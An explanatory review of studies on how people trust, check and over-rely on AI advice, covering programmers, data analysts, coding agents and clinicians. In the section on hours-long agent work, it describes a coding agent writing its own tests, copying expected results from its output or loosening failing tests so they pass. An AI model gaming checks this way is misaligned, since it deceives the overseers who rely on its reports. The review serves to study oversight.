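People can be slow to trust an AI again after seeing it fail. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) measured this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 invented questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and confidence score. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgement and then learned the truth. The scores were normally a good guide, since right answers scored between 45% and 85% and wrong ones between 20% and 55%. For one group, however, the answers to questions 11 to 15 were all wrong but had scores of at least 70%.

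People who saw wrong answers with very high confidence scores bet five cents on average and were right in 78% of their judgements, compared with seven cents and 89% in a group that saw no such errors. Seeing five right answers with very low confidence scores did less harm.

The researchers also varied the number of confident errors. After five, people's judgements recovered almost completely. They used the scores to tell right answers from wrong ones correctly 86% of the time up to question 40 and 90% after that, close to the 92% for people who had seen no errors. But they kept betting less, at 5.3 to 5.4 cents compared with 6.6 to 6.8 for those who had seen no errors. After nine confident errors, people earned 2.9 cents per question instead of 5.3.

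Some caution was reasonable, because the scores had been misleading five times in a row without warning. But the next 45 scores were sound, so continued caution hurt people's results. This lasting caution is also the best argument against exaggerating confidence to get people to follow good advice. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that Vodrahalli's study did not examine what happens over time.

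### Deciding whether to let the AI answer

People sometimes have to decide whether to let an AI act before they know what it will do, so they have nothing to check and must go by its record. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied this in trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players in nine teams and 16 AI agents. In one part of each game, an AI teammate could buzz in and answer by itself, and a wrong answer lost the team points. The players could mute it for the rest of the game.

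Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting the AI than they would have by leaving it on, and these eight achieved 79% of their maximum possible gain. However, they muted it at the best moment in only 9% of cases and too late in 73%. That comparison is harsh, since the best moment can be identified only by knowing every question and answer in advance. Some delay is unavoidable because a team needs to see a few errors before it has any reason to mute. When teams muted too early, they were almost ten questions early on average and lost any points the AI would have earned in that time.

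In another part of the game, teams gave an answer, saw suggestions from two AIs with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 43% of the time and their final ones 82%, better than the 78% they would have got by always picking the better of the two AI answers. But the few times players chose by confidence score, they were right only 52.3% of the time. Different groups had built the AIs, and a score of 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. When asked which element lies midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%.

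Players got better at choosing. When the AIs disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time early in the tournament and 75.0% later. The players were skilled and motivated, worked with the same AIs repeatedly, and found out within a minute or so whether they had been right.

### Why feedback is scarce

Few users have all of these advantages. A programmer can run a test, but someone who asks a chatbot about diet or investments may wait years for the result. Jones and colleagues give several other reasons. People mostly ask about things they don't know, which makes mistakes hard to spot. Results often have many causes, so a rejected job applicant can't tell whether the AI's cover letter advice was to blame. Some questions, such as whether to forgive a friend, never get a definite answer.

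The feedback people do get can mislead them. Suppose a tenant's lease requires 30 days' notice and the assistant says 60. The landlord has no reason to object to early notice, so the tenant moves out a month later than necessary and assumes the answer was right. People also get no feedback on most of the answers they reject. A tenant who ignores the assistant and asks a neighbour rarely learns that the assistant was right.

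Users can create feedback by checking answers. By reading the clause, the tenant learns both the notice period and whether the assistant got it right, so a check is worth a little more than the error it might catch. But it takes many checks to establish that the error rate is low. If the tenant checks 20 answers and all are right, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%. To be reasonably sure that it is below 9%, the threshold for a five-minute check, the tenant would need 32 right answers in a row. For 2%, the tenant would need about 150, all from the same version of the assistant and on similar questions.

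## Programmers, data analysts and mathematicians

A programmer can find out within seconds whether AI-written code runs, and a machine can repeat a check on every later version with almost no extra effort. By the rule for when a check is worthwhile, people should check more often when checking is easier. How much the extra checking helps depends on which errors the checks can find.

### What each check can miss

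Programmers have five common ways to check a piece of code.

| Check | What happens | What it catches well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Someone follows the code line by line | A wrong approach, needless steps | Slips in long or unfamiliar code, wrong assumptions about the data |
| Running | The programmer executes the code on real or sample input | Crashes, absurd results | Wrong results that look plausible, failures on other inputs |
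| Type check | A program confirms that every operation gets the right kind of data | Text where a number belongs | The right kind of data with the wrong value, such as cents instead of dollars |
| Automated tests | A program runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones | Errors in known cases, later changes that break them | Cases nobody chose, wrong expected results |
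| Review | A second person reads the code and its purpose | Misunderstandings peculiar to the author | Misunderstandings that both people share, slips in very large changes |

A type check covers all the code for one narrow kind of error. Tests can detect almost any kind, but only on the inputs someone chose. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need almost 600 years to try them all. Programmers therefore test a few typical inputs and a few awkward ones, such as zero, and assume the code handles the rest similarly.

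### When every test passes

Tests check whether a program meets its specification, the statement of what it should do, but the specification can itself be wrong. Suppose a letting agency wants a program to work out when a tenancy ends. A manager specifies, "The tenancy ends 60 days after the tenant gives notice." An AI tool writes a program that adds 60 days to the date of notice, along with three tests, including one for a leap year. But under the agency's leases, a tenancy ends on the last day of a month, at least 60 days after notice.

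| Notice given | Date the test expects | Date the program gives | Date under the lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | April 30 | April 30 | April 30 |
| March 10, 2027 | May 9 | May 9 | May 31 |
| February 1, 2028 | April 1 | April 1 | April 30 |

All three tests pass, and so does the type check, because the program takes a date and returns a date. A colleague who compares the code with the specification finds that they match. Yet a tenant who gives notice on March 10, 2027 gets an end date 22 days too early.

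A hundred more tests would not help if whoever wrote them took the expected dates from the manager's sentence. The hourly plots on the Royal Majesty failed for the same reason. The agency needs an expected date from another source, such as the lease or a past tenancy that ended without dispute. It also has to pick a case where the dates would differ, since notice on March 1 would give the same date either way.

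### How analysts check

In data analysis, code can also go wrong by misreading the data. Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, watched 22 people who analyse data at a large software company check an AI's work. Thirteen of them could write simple programs at most. For each task, the participants saw a question, the AI's answer, its code, an explanation in plain language, and the data before, during and after the analysis, and had to decide whether the answer was right.

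OpenAI's Code Interpreter had made a real mistake in eight of the ten tasks. When asked how many items bought in November had been returned, it added up units instead of counting distinct products. When asked for the five top-rated Nivea products, it left out those listed under "Nivea Men". The code ran without trouble in both cases.

The participants carried out 52 checks, 39 of them on flawed analyses. In 41 of the 52, they started with the procedure to see what the AI had done. Once something looked wrong, many turned to the data to see whether the numbers made sense. They did this on 17 of the 31 occasions when someone had noticed a possible problem but not yet confirmed it.

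Some of the most useful checks took only a moment. One analyst thought that 2,800 flights in a day "felt like a lot", and another noticed *Jurassic World* in a list that should have contained only Bollywood films. These checks work because they draw on knowledge the analyst did not get from the AI.

Other checks failed because the analysts' expectations came from the AI. One analyst looked at the orders data, used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should look like, and accepted the wrong answer because it matched. Another doubted a table of flights but grew more confident after comparing the AI's explanation with its code and the data.

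Gu and colleagues do not report an overreliance rate, but their counts give an idea of how much participants missed. Participants noticed a possible problem in 34 of the 52 analyses, and at least two of those 34 were correct. So they suspected nothing in at least seven of the 39 flawed analyses, although they had all just practised on a flawed example and knew they were supposed to look for mistakes. The data were unfamiliar, which probably made the task harder than checking an analysis of one's own sales figures. But participants also had a warning and 40 quiet minutes, which probably made it easier and which few people get at work.

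### How researchers who program check

Scientists write much of their own software, often without knowing what the right result should look like. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 506 usable accounts from a summer 2025 survey, in which researchers described one recent task they had done with AI and how they had judged the result. Almost all the accounts came from the United States, and the typical respondent had programmed for six years.

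| Check | Share of accounts that mention it |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a chart | 16.2% |
| Used own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared with a known result | 7.5% |
| Ran automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague | 2.0% |
| Did the calculation by hand | 1.2% |

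The figure for automated tests probably understates how much these researchers test. O'Brien and colleagues counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the respondent clearly meant automated tests. In the sameLine of evidence, 28.7% of the respondents said they regularly use such tests in their programming. People also leave things out when they describe a task in a sentence or two.

The checks varied with the task in fairly sensible ways. Of 100 people who had worked on charts, 56 judged the result by looking at it, which is enough if the AI only changed the colours. Only seven of the 59 who had done mathematical or scientific computing relied solely on running the code. Debugging is more worrying, because 31 of 88 people only ran the code again. The error message may have disappeared because the AI fixed the fault or because it removed the line that reported it.

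O'Brien and colleagues think it is more important for a check to bring in evidence from outside the exchange with the AI than to be formal. Just running the code or asking the same AI to explain it doesn't provide such evidence. One researcher got some by making two small data files with obvious right answers and running the code on them. This takes minutes and would have exposed several of the errors in the experiment by Gu and colleagues.

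Researchers' confidence in their checking was not reliably linked to which checks they reported or how many. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool (a correlation of 0.33) and in their own ability to do the task alone (0.30). Experienced programmers were more confident but did not report different checks. People with less than about four years of experience tended to trust the tool more than themselves, while those with more experience tended to trust themselves more. Short accounts are a crude measure of checking, so the analysis may have missed a real link. Still, the result does not support treating a colleague's confidence as evidence of a thorough check.

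### Developers' estimates of their own speed

Programmers learn quickly whether code runs, but not how much time an AI tool saves them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each task.

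The developers expected AI to reduce their task times by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced them by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI than without it. The true slowdown could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% reduction they perceived.

In Lee and See's terms this is poor calibration, although it concerns the tool's usefulness rather than the correctness of its answers. It can still distort reliance, because someone who overestimates the time saved will use the tool for tasks that are quicker without it.

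Another study from that period found a speedup. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task and estimated that AI features made them about 21% faster, with a wide margin of error. An engineer given a set task has more to gain from AI than a developer who already knows the project thoroughly, which may explain some of the difference.

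METR (2026) published results in February 2026 from a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (plausible range 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero, so either result could be due to chance.

METR considers the new figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. One completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Lower pay ($50 an hour, down from $150) probably made people choosier. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

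Refusing to work without AI shows strong reliance, but it doesn't show that the reliance is well founded, since the developers who were slower with AI in 2025 also thought it had helped them. TFD (2026) did find some evidence that developers can tell where AI helps most. Its reanalysis of the new data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speedup of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. If that difference holds up, the developers' forecasts were somewhat informative, even if they were too optimistic.

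In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI. METR questions whether the gains are that large. Its own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed. AI tools have improved so much that the 2025 slowdown is a poor guide to their effect on speed today, and some of the large gains may be real. But developers' impressions are still weak evidence of the size of those gains.

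### What developers say and what they do

Developers most often say they trust AI output when they can easily verify it. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 14,304 people chose the statement that best described their trust in AI output, and 48.0% chose this one. Another 16.3% said they trust it only for low-risk tasks, 12.3% said they do not trust it for most tasks, and 6.6% said they trust it for many tasks, including important decisions.

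Stack Overflow describes the change in trust from 31% in 2025 to 87% in 2026 as a huge increase, but the two figures aren't comparable. The 87% combines every answer that mentions some trust, while the 2025 survey asked how far developers trusted the accuracy of AI output, without conditions. Someone who trusts only what they can verify could have answered "no" in 2025 and counted as trusting in 2026. According to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*, trust in accuracy had fallen from 43% to 33% in the 2025 survey.

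Developers use AI in ways that fit their stated caution. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% use AI to generate code in areas they know well, while only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot software customers already use, where mistakes are most serious.

Some coding agents, which are AI tools that edit files and run commands by themselves, ask for permission before each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's agent, approve 97% of these requests. That rate alone is little evidence of overreliance, because most commands are harmless and approving them is correct.

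Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more permission requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most permission requests with the classifier, and they probably overstate the classifier's advantage. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no code of their own to lose. A fair comparison also needs the rate at which the classifier blocks safe commands, since a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic does not give that rate for this experiment. But these limitations do not easily explain the decline over a session,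 which resembles what happens when people search X-ray images for rare targets.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work. A plan is short, uses ordinary language, and deals with what the user wants, which they already know. A rejection doesn't always mean the user caught an error, since they may have changed their mind, but it does show that someone read the plan. The same person can evidently review one kind of output carefully and approve another with little review.

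Experience seems to change how people supervise agents. The Decoder reports from Anthropic's data that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) finds that experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have switched from approving every step to watching for trouble, which would be sensible. They may also take on harder tasks, where more goes wrong. Anthropic notes that some people may just be changing default settings they never liked.

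Knowledge of the subject appears to matter more to success than a job in software. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions and uses Claude's ratings of each user's expertise at the task. Novices' sessions met the strictest standard of success 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for users with intermediate or higher expertise. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code in 19% of cases and everyone else in 5 to 7%. People outside software jobs did almost as well as people in software jobs.

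These results are partly circular. One sign of expertise was what the user asked Claude to verify, and one sign of success was that tests passed, so a user who asked for tests could score higher on both. The researchers also couldn't see what happened to the code after the session ended.

### Hours of work at once

An agent can now do in one go work that would take a person a day or more. The research group Epoch AI examined the public code of OpenAI's agent Codex and found that on a small but growing share of days, one contributor's changes would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. These estimates are rough because AI models made them. In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey 2027*, 76% of developers said they can't verify AI-written code fast enough. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it has an interest in that answer, but the answer is believable.

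The chance of a serious fault grows with the number of changes in a delivery. If an agent makes 40 changes, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious fault, there is a 33% chance that at least one is faulty, even though a programmer might reasonably accept any single change unchecked. Rejecting the whole delivery would throw away mostly good work, so the programmer has to find any faulty changes. An overreliance rate does not measure how well they do this.

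The programmer also knows less about how the work was done. People who write code themselves remember what they tried and which shortcuts they took. In the 400,000 sessions Anthropic studied, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, and each instruction set off about ten actions by the agent. The agent can summarise its work, but a summary has the same weaknesses as any other explanation and can leave out an important step. Users may also not read the code itself, and one respondent told O'Brien and colleagues that the longer the code was, "the less I read it".

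The agent may also have written the tests. If it misunderstood the task, its tests can contain the same misunderstanding, like the letting agency's. It may have copied the expected results from the program's own output, in which case the tests would pass even if that output was wrong. Or it may have loosened a test that kept failing. A programmer can't tell from a report that 200 tests passed whether any of these things happened.

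A programmer can check such tests by deliberately breaking the code, for example by changing 60 days to 61. If the tests still pass, they are worthless for that line. A failure shows that the tests are sensitive to the code, but not that the specification is right. The letting agency's tests would also fail, even though its specification is wrong. To test the specification, the programmer needs a few expected results from an independent source. O'Brien and colleagues expect that scientists who use agents will spend less time devising checks and more time judging whether the agent's checks were suitable.

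### A proof that a machine has checked

Mathematics has the most reliable automatic check. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain problems are for computers (*How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*, The New York Times, 2026). *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, reports that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof in the language Lean.

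The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle made up of a list of conditions. Each condition names three yes-or-no variables and a value for each, and is met if at least one variable has its stated value. The task is to find out whether any assignment of values meets all the conditions. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ possible assignments. Some methods need fewer steps than trying them all, but the hypothesis was that every method needs at least cⁿ steps on the hardest puzzles, for some fixed number c greater than 1. Refuting it requires showing that for any such c, however close to 1, some method needs fewer than cⁿ steps once n is large enough.

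Experts check an ordinary proof by reading it, which may take months, and they may overlook a gap. In Lean, the author writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check is the same whether the author is a famous mathematician or an AI system with a record of mistakes. A reader does not need to follow the proof or know how the AI found it.

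Trust now rests on the kernel, the basic axioms and, above all, the formal statement of the theorem. Many people use the same kernel for many proofs, so a serious fault in it would probably come to light. But the formal statement is new each time, and the kernel cannot check whether it means what its author intended.

Changing the order of a few words can make a formalised claim trivial. Suppose the intended claim is that one program solves puzzles of every size quickly, but someone formalises the claim that for every size there is a program that solves puzzles of that size quickly. The second claim is trivially true because there are only finitely many different puzzles with, say, 50 variables, so a program could contain a table of all the answers. Lean would accept a correct proof of either claim.

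Someone who knows the subject therefore has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, such as what counts as a program and as a step. These are usually much shorter than the proof, so checking them takes far less work than reading everything. Like the letting agency's manager, this person has to check that the specification matches what people want, while the machine can check the work against the specification.

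People also have to judge what a correct result is good for. A method that needs fewer steps on large enough puzzles can still be useless on any puzzle a company wants to solve. Fortnow reports that researchers posted simpler proofs of the refutation within days. The kernel could check the result without them, but they help people understand why it is true and where else the idea might work.

### Which laboratory findings hold

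The tendency to miss rare errors also appears in this group. Professional testers approved most of the dangerous commands and did worse as the session went on, even though a single command takes seconds to read. An automatic check is a better remedy than telling people to concentrate, because its accuracy does not decline over a session.

Much of the evidence also fits the view that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. Developers say they trust what they can verify, keep AI away from the systems where errors would do the most harm, and give more attention to plans than to commands. Researchers use more checks for mathematics than for charts. None of this evidence comes from experiments that varied how much effort checking took for programmers, so habit may explain some of it.

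Explanations can mislead professionals too. In the study by Gu and colleagues, the AI's explanations misled two of the analysts who used them to check its answers. The study was too small to show how often this happens and had no comparison group without explanations, but it agrees with earlier findings that data scientists trusted interpretability tools too readily.

Feedback helps less than experiments in which participants immediately see the right answer would suggest. Programmers get more feedback than almost anyone, but most of it concerns whether their code runs. METR's developers did not learn from it how much time they were losing, and the letting agency would not learn that its end dates were wrong until a tenant complained.

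## Clinicians

Doctors seldom get feedback as quickly as programmers do. A doctor who accepts or rejects an AI's reading of a scan may wait months to learn whether the decision was right, and sometimes never finds out.

### One flagged scan

Suppose an AI tool draws a box around a small pale patch on a routine mammogram (a breast X-ray). The radiologist reading it can clear the patient until her next screening or call her back for tests.

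Some checks take less than a minute. The radiologist can see whether there is anything in the box, whether a skin fold or an old scar explains it, and whether the patch was already there two years ago. These checks can expose a plain mistake, but finding out whether the patch is cancer takes more imaging and perhaps a biopsy. If the radiologist clears the patient, there is no biopsy, and the radiologist may never learn whether that was the right decision. A missed cancer may turn up at the next screening, when someone else may read the scan, and some cancers grow so slowly that they never cause symptoms.

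The feedback is therefore one-sided as well as late. Suppose the tool flags 50 mammograms, five of which show a cancer. The radiologist calls back 20 of the patients, including four of the five with cancer. Their tests show that the tool was right about 20% of them, although it was right about only 10% of the 50 scans it flagged. For now, the radiologist hears nothing about the fifth cancer, the one case where overruling the tool was a mistake.

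Experiments avoid this problem by using cases with known answers, so the doctors in them face a different situation from the one at work.

### Language models with planted errors

The most direct recent evidence on overreliance comes from trials in which researchers planted errors in a language model's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes one such trial, conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

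Reviewers scored the quality of the reasoning without knowing each physician's group. Scores averaged 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the planted errors, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Only three of the six cases had errors, and the loss on those three was about 28 points if the errors did no harm on the others. The course did not fully protect these physicians from the errors, but since all of them had taken it, the trial can't show whether it helped. The trial also had no group without AI, so it couldn't test whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

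*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial that tested a remedy. In it, 72 physicians with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, again with three planted errors. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and an accuracy rating from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9).

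Planted errors probably make the method look more effective than it is, though. ChatGPT had not made these mistakes, so other models were likely to catch them. Those models may be worse at catching mistakes that language models tend to share.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) used the AI's natural errors instead. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In a random selection of these, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The doctors' three best guesses included the right diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The doctors had no reference works in either condition, which probably made the assistant look more useful than it would be in a real clinic. At least one of the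 researchers is affiliated with the assistant's maker.

When the AI assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. In the other consultations, the assistant ran in the background and doctors couldn't see its suggestions, but they still made the same mistake as the assistant 38.8% of the time. Treating 55.8% as the rate of overreliance would therefore greatly overstate the assistant's influence. The 17-point difference could be due to chance.

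### Citations that seem to support the answer

Doctors might catch more errors if they could read the evidence behind an answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied this with 46 physicians in dermatology. They used an AI assistant called CORA, which ran on the language model Llama-4 Scout and quoted passages from guidelines and a textbook. The physicians first answered each of 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer and its passages, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

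| | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician first wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician first right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When physicians thought a passage supported a wrong answer, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases (bottom row). Chanda and colleagues warn that an on-topic citation that doesn't prove the claim may be more dangerous than no citation.

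The same counts also show underreliance. In the 144 disagreements with apparent support, CORA was right 121 times, so following it was a good strategy. In the 75 without apparent support, CORA was still right 50 times, but the physicians mostly stuck to their own answers. They would have got 30 more answers right across all these disagreements by always following CORA.

The researchers did not control which passages seemed supportive. A physician already persuaded by CORA's answer may have read the passages more generously, in which case the citations did not cause the switch. The figure for wrong answers with apparent support also rests on only 23 decisions.

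### Heat maps, marks and reasoning

Medical image tools often show a heat map to explain their output, colouring the parts of the image that influenced it most. In theory, a doctor who sees the colour in an irrelevant place will distrust the result. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asking 457 hospital clinicians to judge from case notes and chest X-rays why patients' lungs were failing.

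The researchers had trained some of the image models to be biased. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The heat maps pointed to irrelevant features such as low bone density.

Clinicians alone were 73.0% accurate. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps. The heat maps' apparent benefit with the biased models, about two points, could be due to chance, although the data don't rule out a benefit of up to seven. Besides being able to read X-rays, a clinician using such a map has to know what the colours mean and how a model might come to depend on bone density.

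Marks on an image can help physicians when the advice is right. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians were most accurate when the advice was labeled as coming from an AI and included marks on the X-ray. Because all the advice was correct, the experiment can't show whether marks also make wrong advice more persuasive. A study described in RSNA's *Incorrect AI advice influences diagnostic decisions* (2024) suggests that physicians may rely too much on an AI that points to a specific area.

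In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with CT or MRI images. One group had no AI. The other three groups saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, while the other two formats made no significant difference.

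When GPT-4 was wrong, the ranked list did the most harm. Radiologists who saw it gave GPT-4's first diagnosis in 63 to 80% of these cases, compared with 25 to 31% in the other two AI groups. The list's five options may look complete, so doctors stop considering other diagnoses.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists spot errors, but their figures support this only weakly. Radiologists who saw only a diagnosis accepted wrong diagnoses no more often than those who saw the reasoning. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it gave its reasoning (80%) than when it gave only a diagnosis (75%) or a ranked list (65% for the first item), so the groups did not receive equally good advice. On cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant advantage.

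Explanations can help specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, adding explanations to the AI's predictions raised the accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%, though 20 of them did worse with the explanations.

### What experience protects against

The best-known experiment on clinicians' experience is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), as summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all right, to make the product credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

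| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists at all three levels of experience did almost equally well when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, those with more experience did better, but even the most experienced got fewer than half of the mammograms right.

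Experience protected readers better against AI errors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of one set of scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% when the AI raised false alarms. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both cases. One reason may be that some of the false alarms were harmless variations in the arteries, which an expert can recognise by their shape, whereas a BI-RADS category is a point on a scale that often can't be determined from any single feature of the image. However, each group made only 30 such readings, so the difference between them may be due to chance.

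Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, report that wrong AI predictions hardly affected the accuracy of 153 primary care physicians, while the accuracy of lay people on an easier task fell by up to 21 points. But the physicians had little accuracy to lose, since they were right only 11.5% of the time when naming a skin disease from a photograph on their own.

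A comparison with 320 medical students on the same photographs is fairer. More of the students were "deferential", meaning they were right only on photographs that the AI also got right. Even this measure partly reflects skill, because someone who ignores the AI but rarely knows the answer will often fit the definition too.

Xu and colleagues also recommend that physicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Seeing the AI's diagnosis first seemed to make more of them defer to it, especially when it came with explanations from a language model, but the order had no detectable effect on their final accuracy.

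The quality of the advice can matter more than who receives it. Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, asked 223 physicians and nurses to judge from photographs whether moisture had softened the skin around a wound. A correct recommendation from an image-recognition model multiplied the odds of a right decision by ten, while longer work experience multiplied them by 1.89. For someone with a 50% chance of being right, a correct recommendation would raise that chance to about 91%, and longer experience would raise it to about 65%. Participants' trust in AI made no significant difference.

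Knowing about AI seems to protect clinicians from its errors less than knowing the task does, though the evidence for this is thinner. The physicians in Pakistan still followed planted errors after taking their course. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) found that dermatologists' interest in technology and confidence in using it had no significant effect on their reliance, while those with more years in dermatology relied on the AI slightly less. This makes sense, since knowledge of skin can give a dermatologist a reason to reject a particular answer. But no trial covered here randomly assigned doctors to receive AI training or go without it.

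### Right advice that doctors reject

Relying less on AI is an improvement only if doctors reject the diagnoses it gets wrong. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, professors rejected the AI's diagnosis more often than senior residents did, but were no more likely to be right when they did so. When the AI disagreed with them, professors accepted its diagnosis 66% of the time, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. When they rejected it, the professors' final diagnosis was right in 11 of 26 cases, the senior residents' in 14 of 30 and the junior residents' in eight of 48.

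Several studies have found that an AI alone does better than doctors who use it. In a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% with conventional resources only. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. GPT-4 alone also beat every group of radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues.

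Doctors have since benefited more from such tools, but doctors using them rarely outperform the tools alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether its assessment came before or after theirs, but doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

An experiment by Küper and colleagues shows how doctors discount good advice. They asked 223 dermatologists, with 15 years' experience on average, to rate 24 photographs of skin lesions on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant". The dermatologists then saw a rating from a simulated AI, which they knew was about 80% accurate, and could move the slider. They were right 64% of the time before seeing the AI's rating and 65% of the time after. If they had followed the AI every time, they would have been right 79% of the time.

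When the clinicians were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%). On average, they moved the slider about a tenth of the way towards the AI's rating. They seem to have treated the advice as a reason to adjust their view slightly, even on lesions where their initial answer was wrong.

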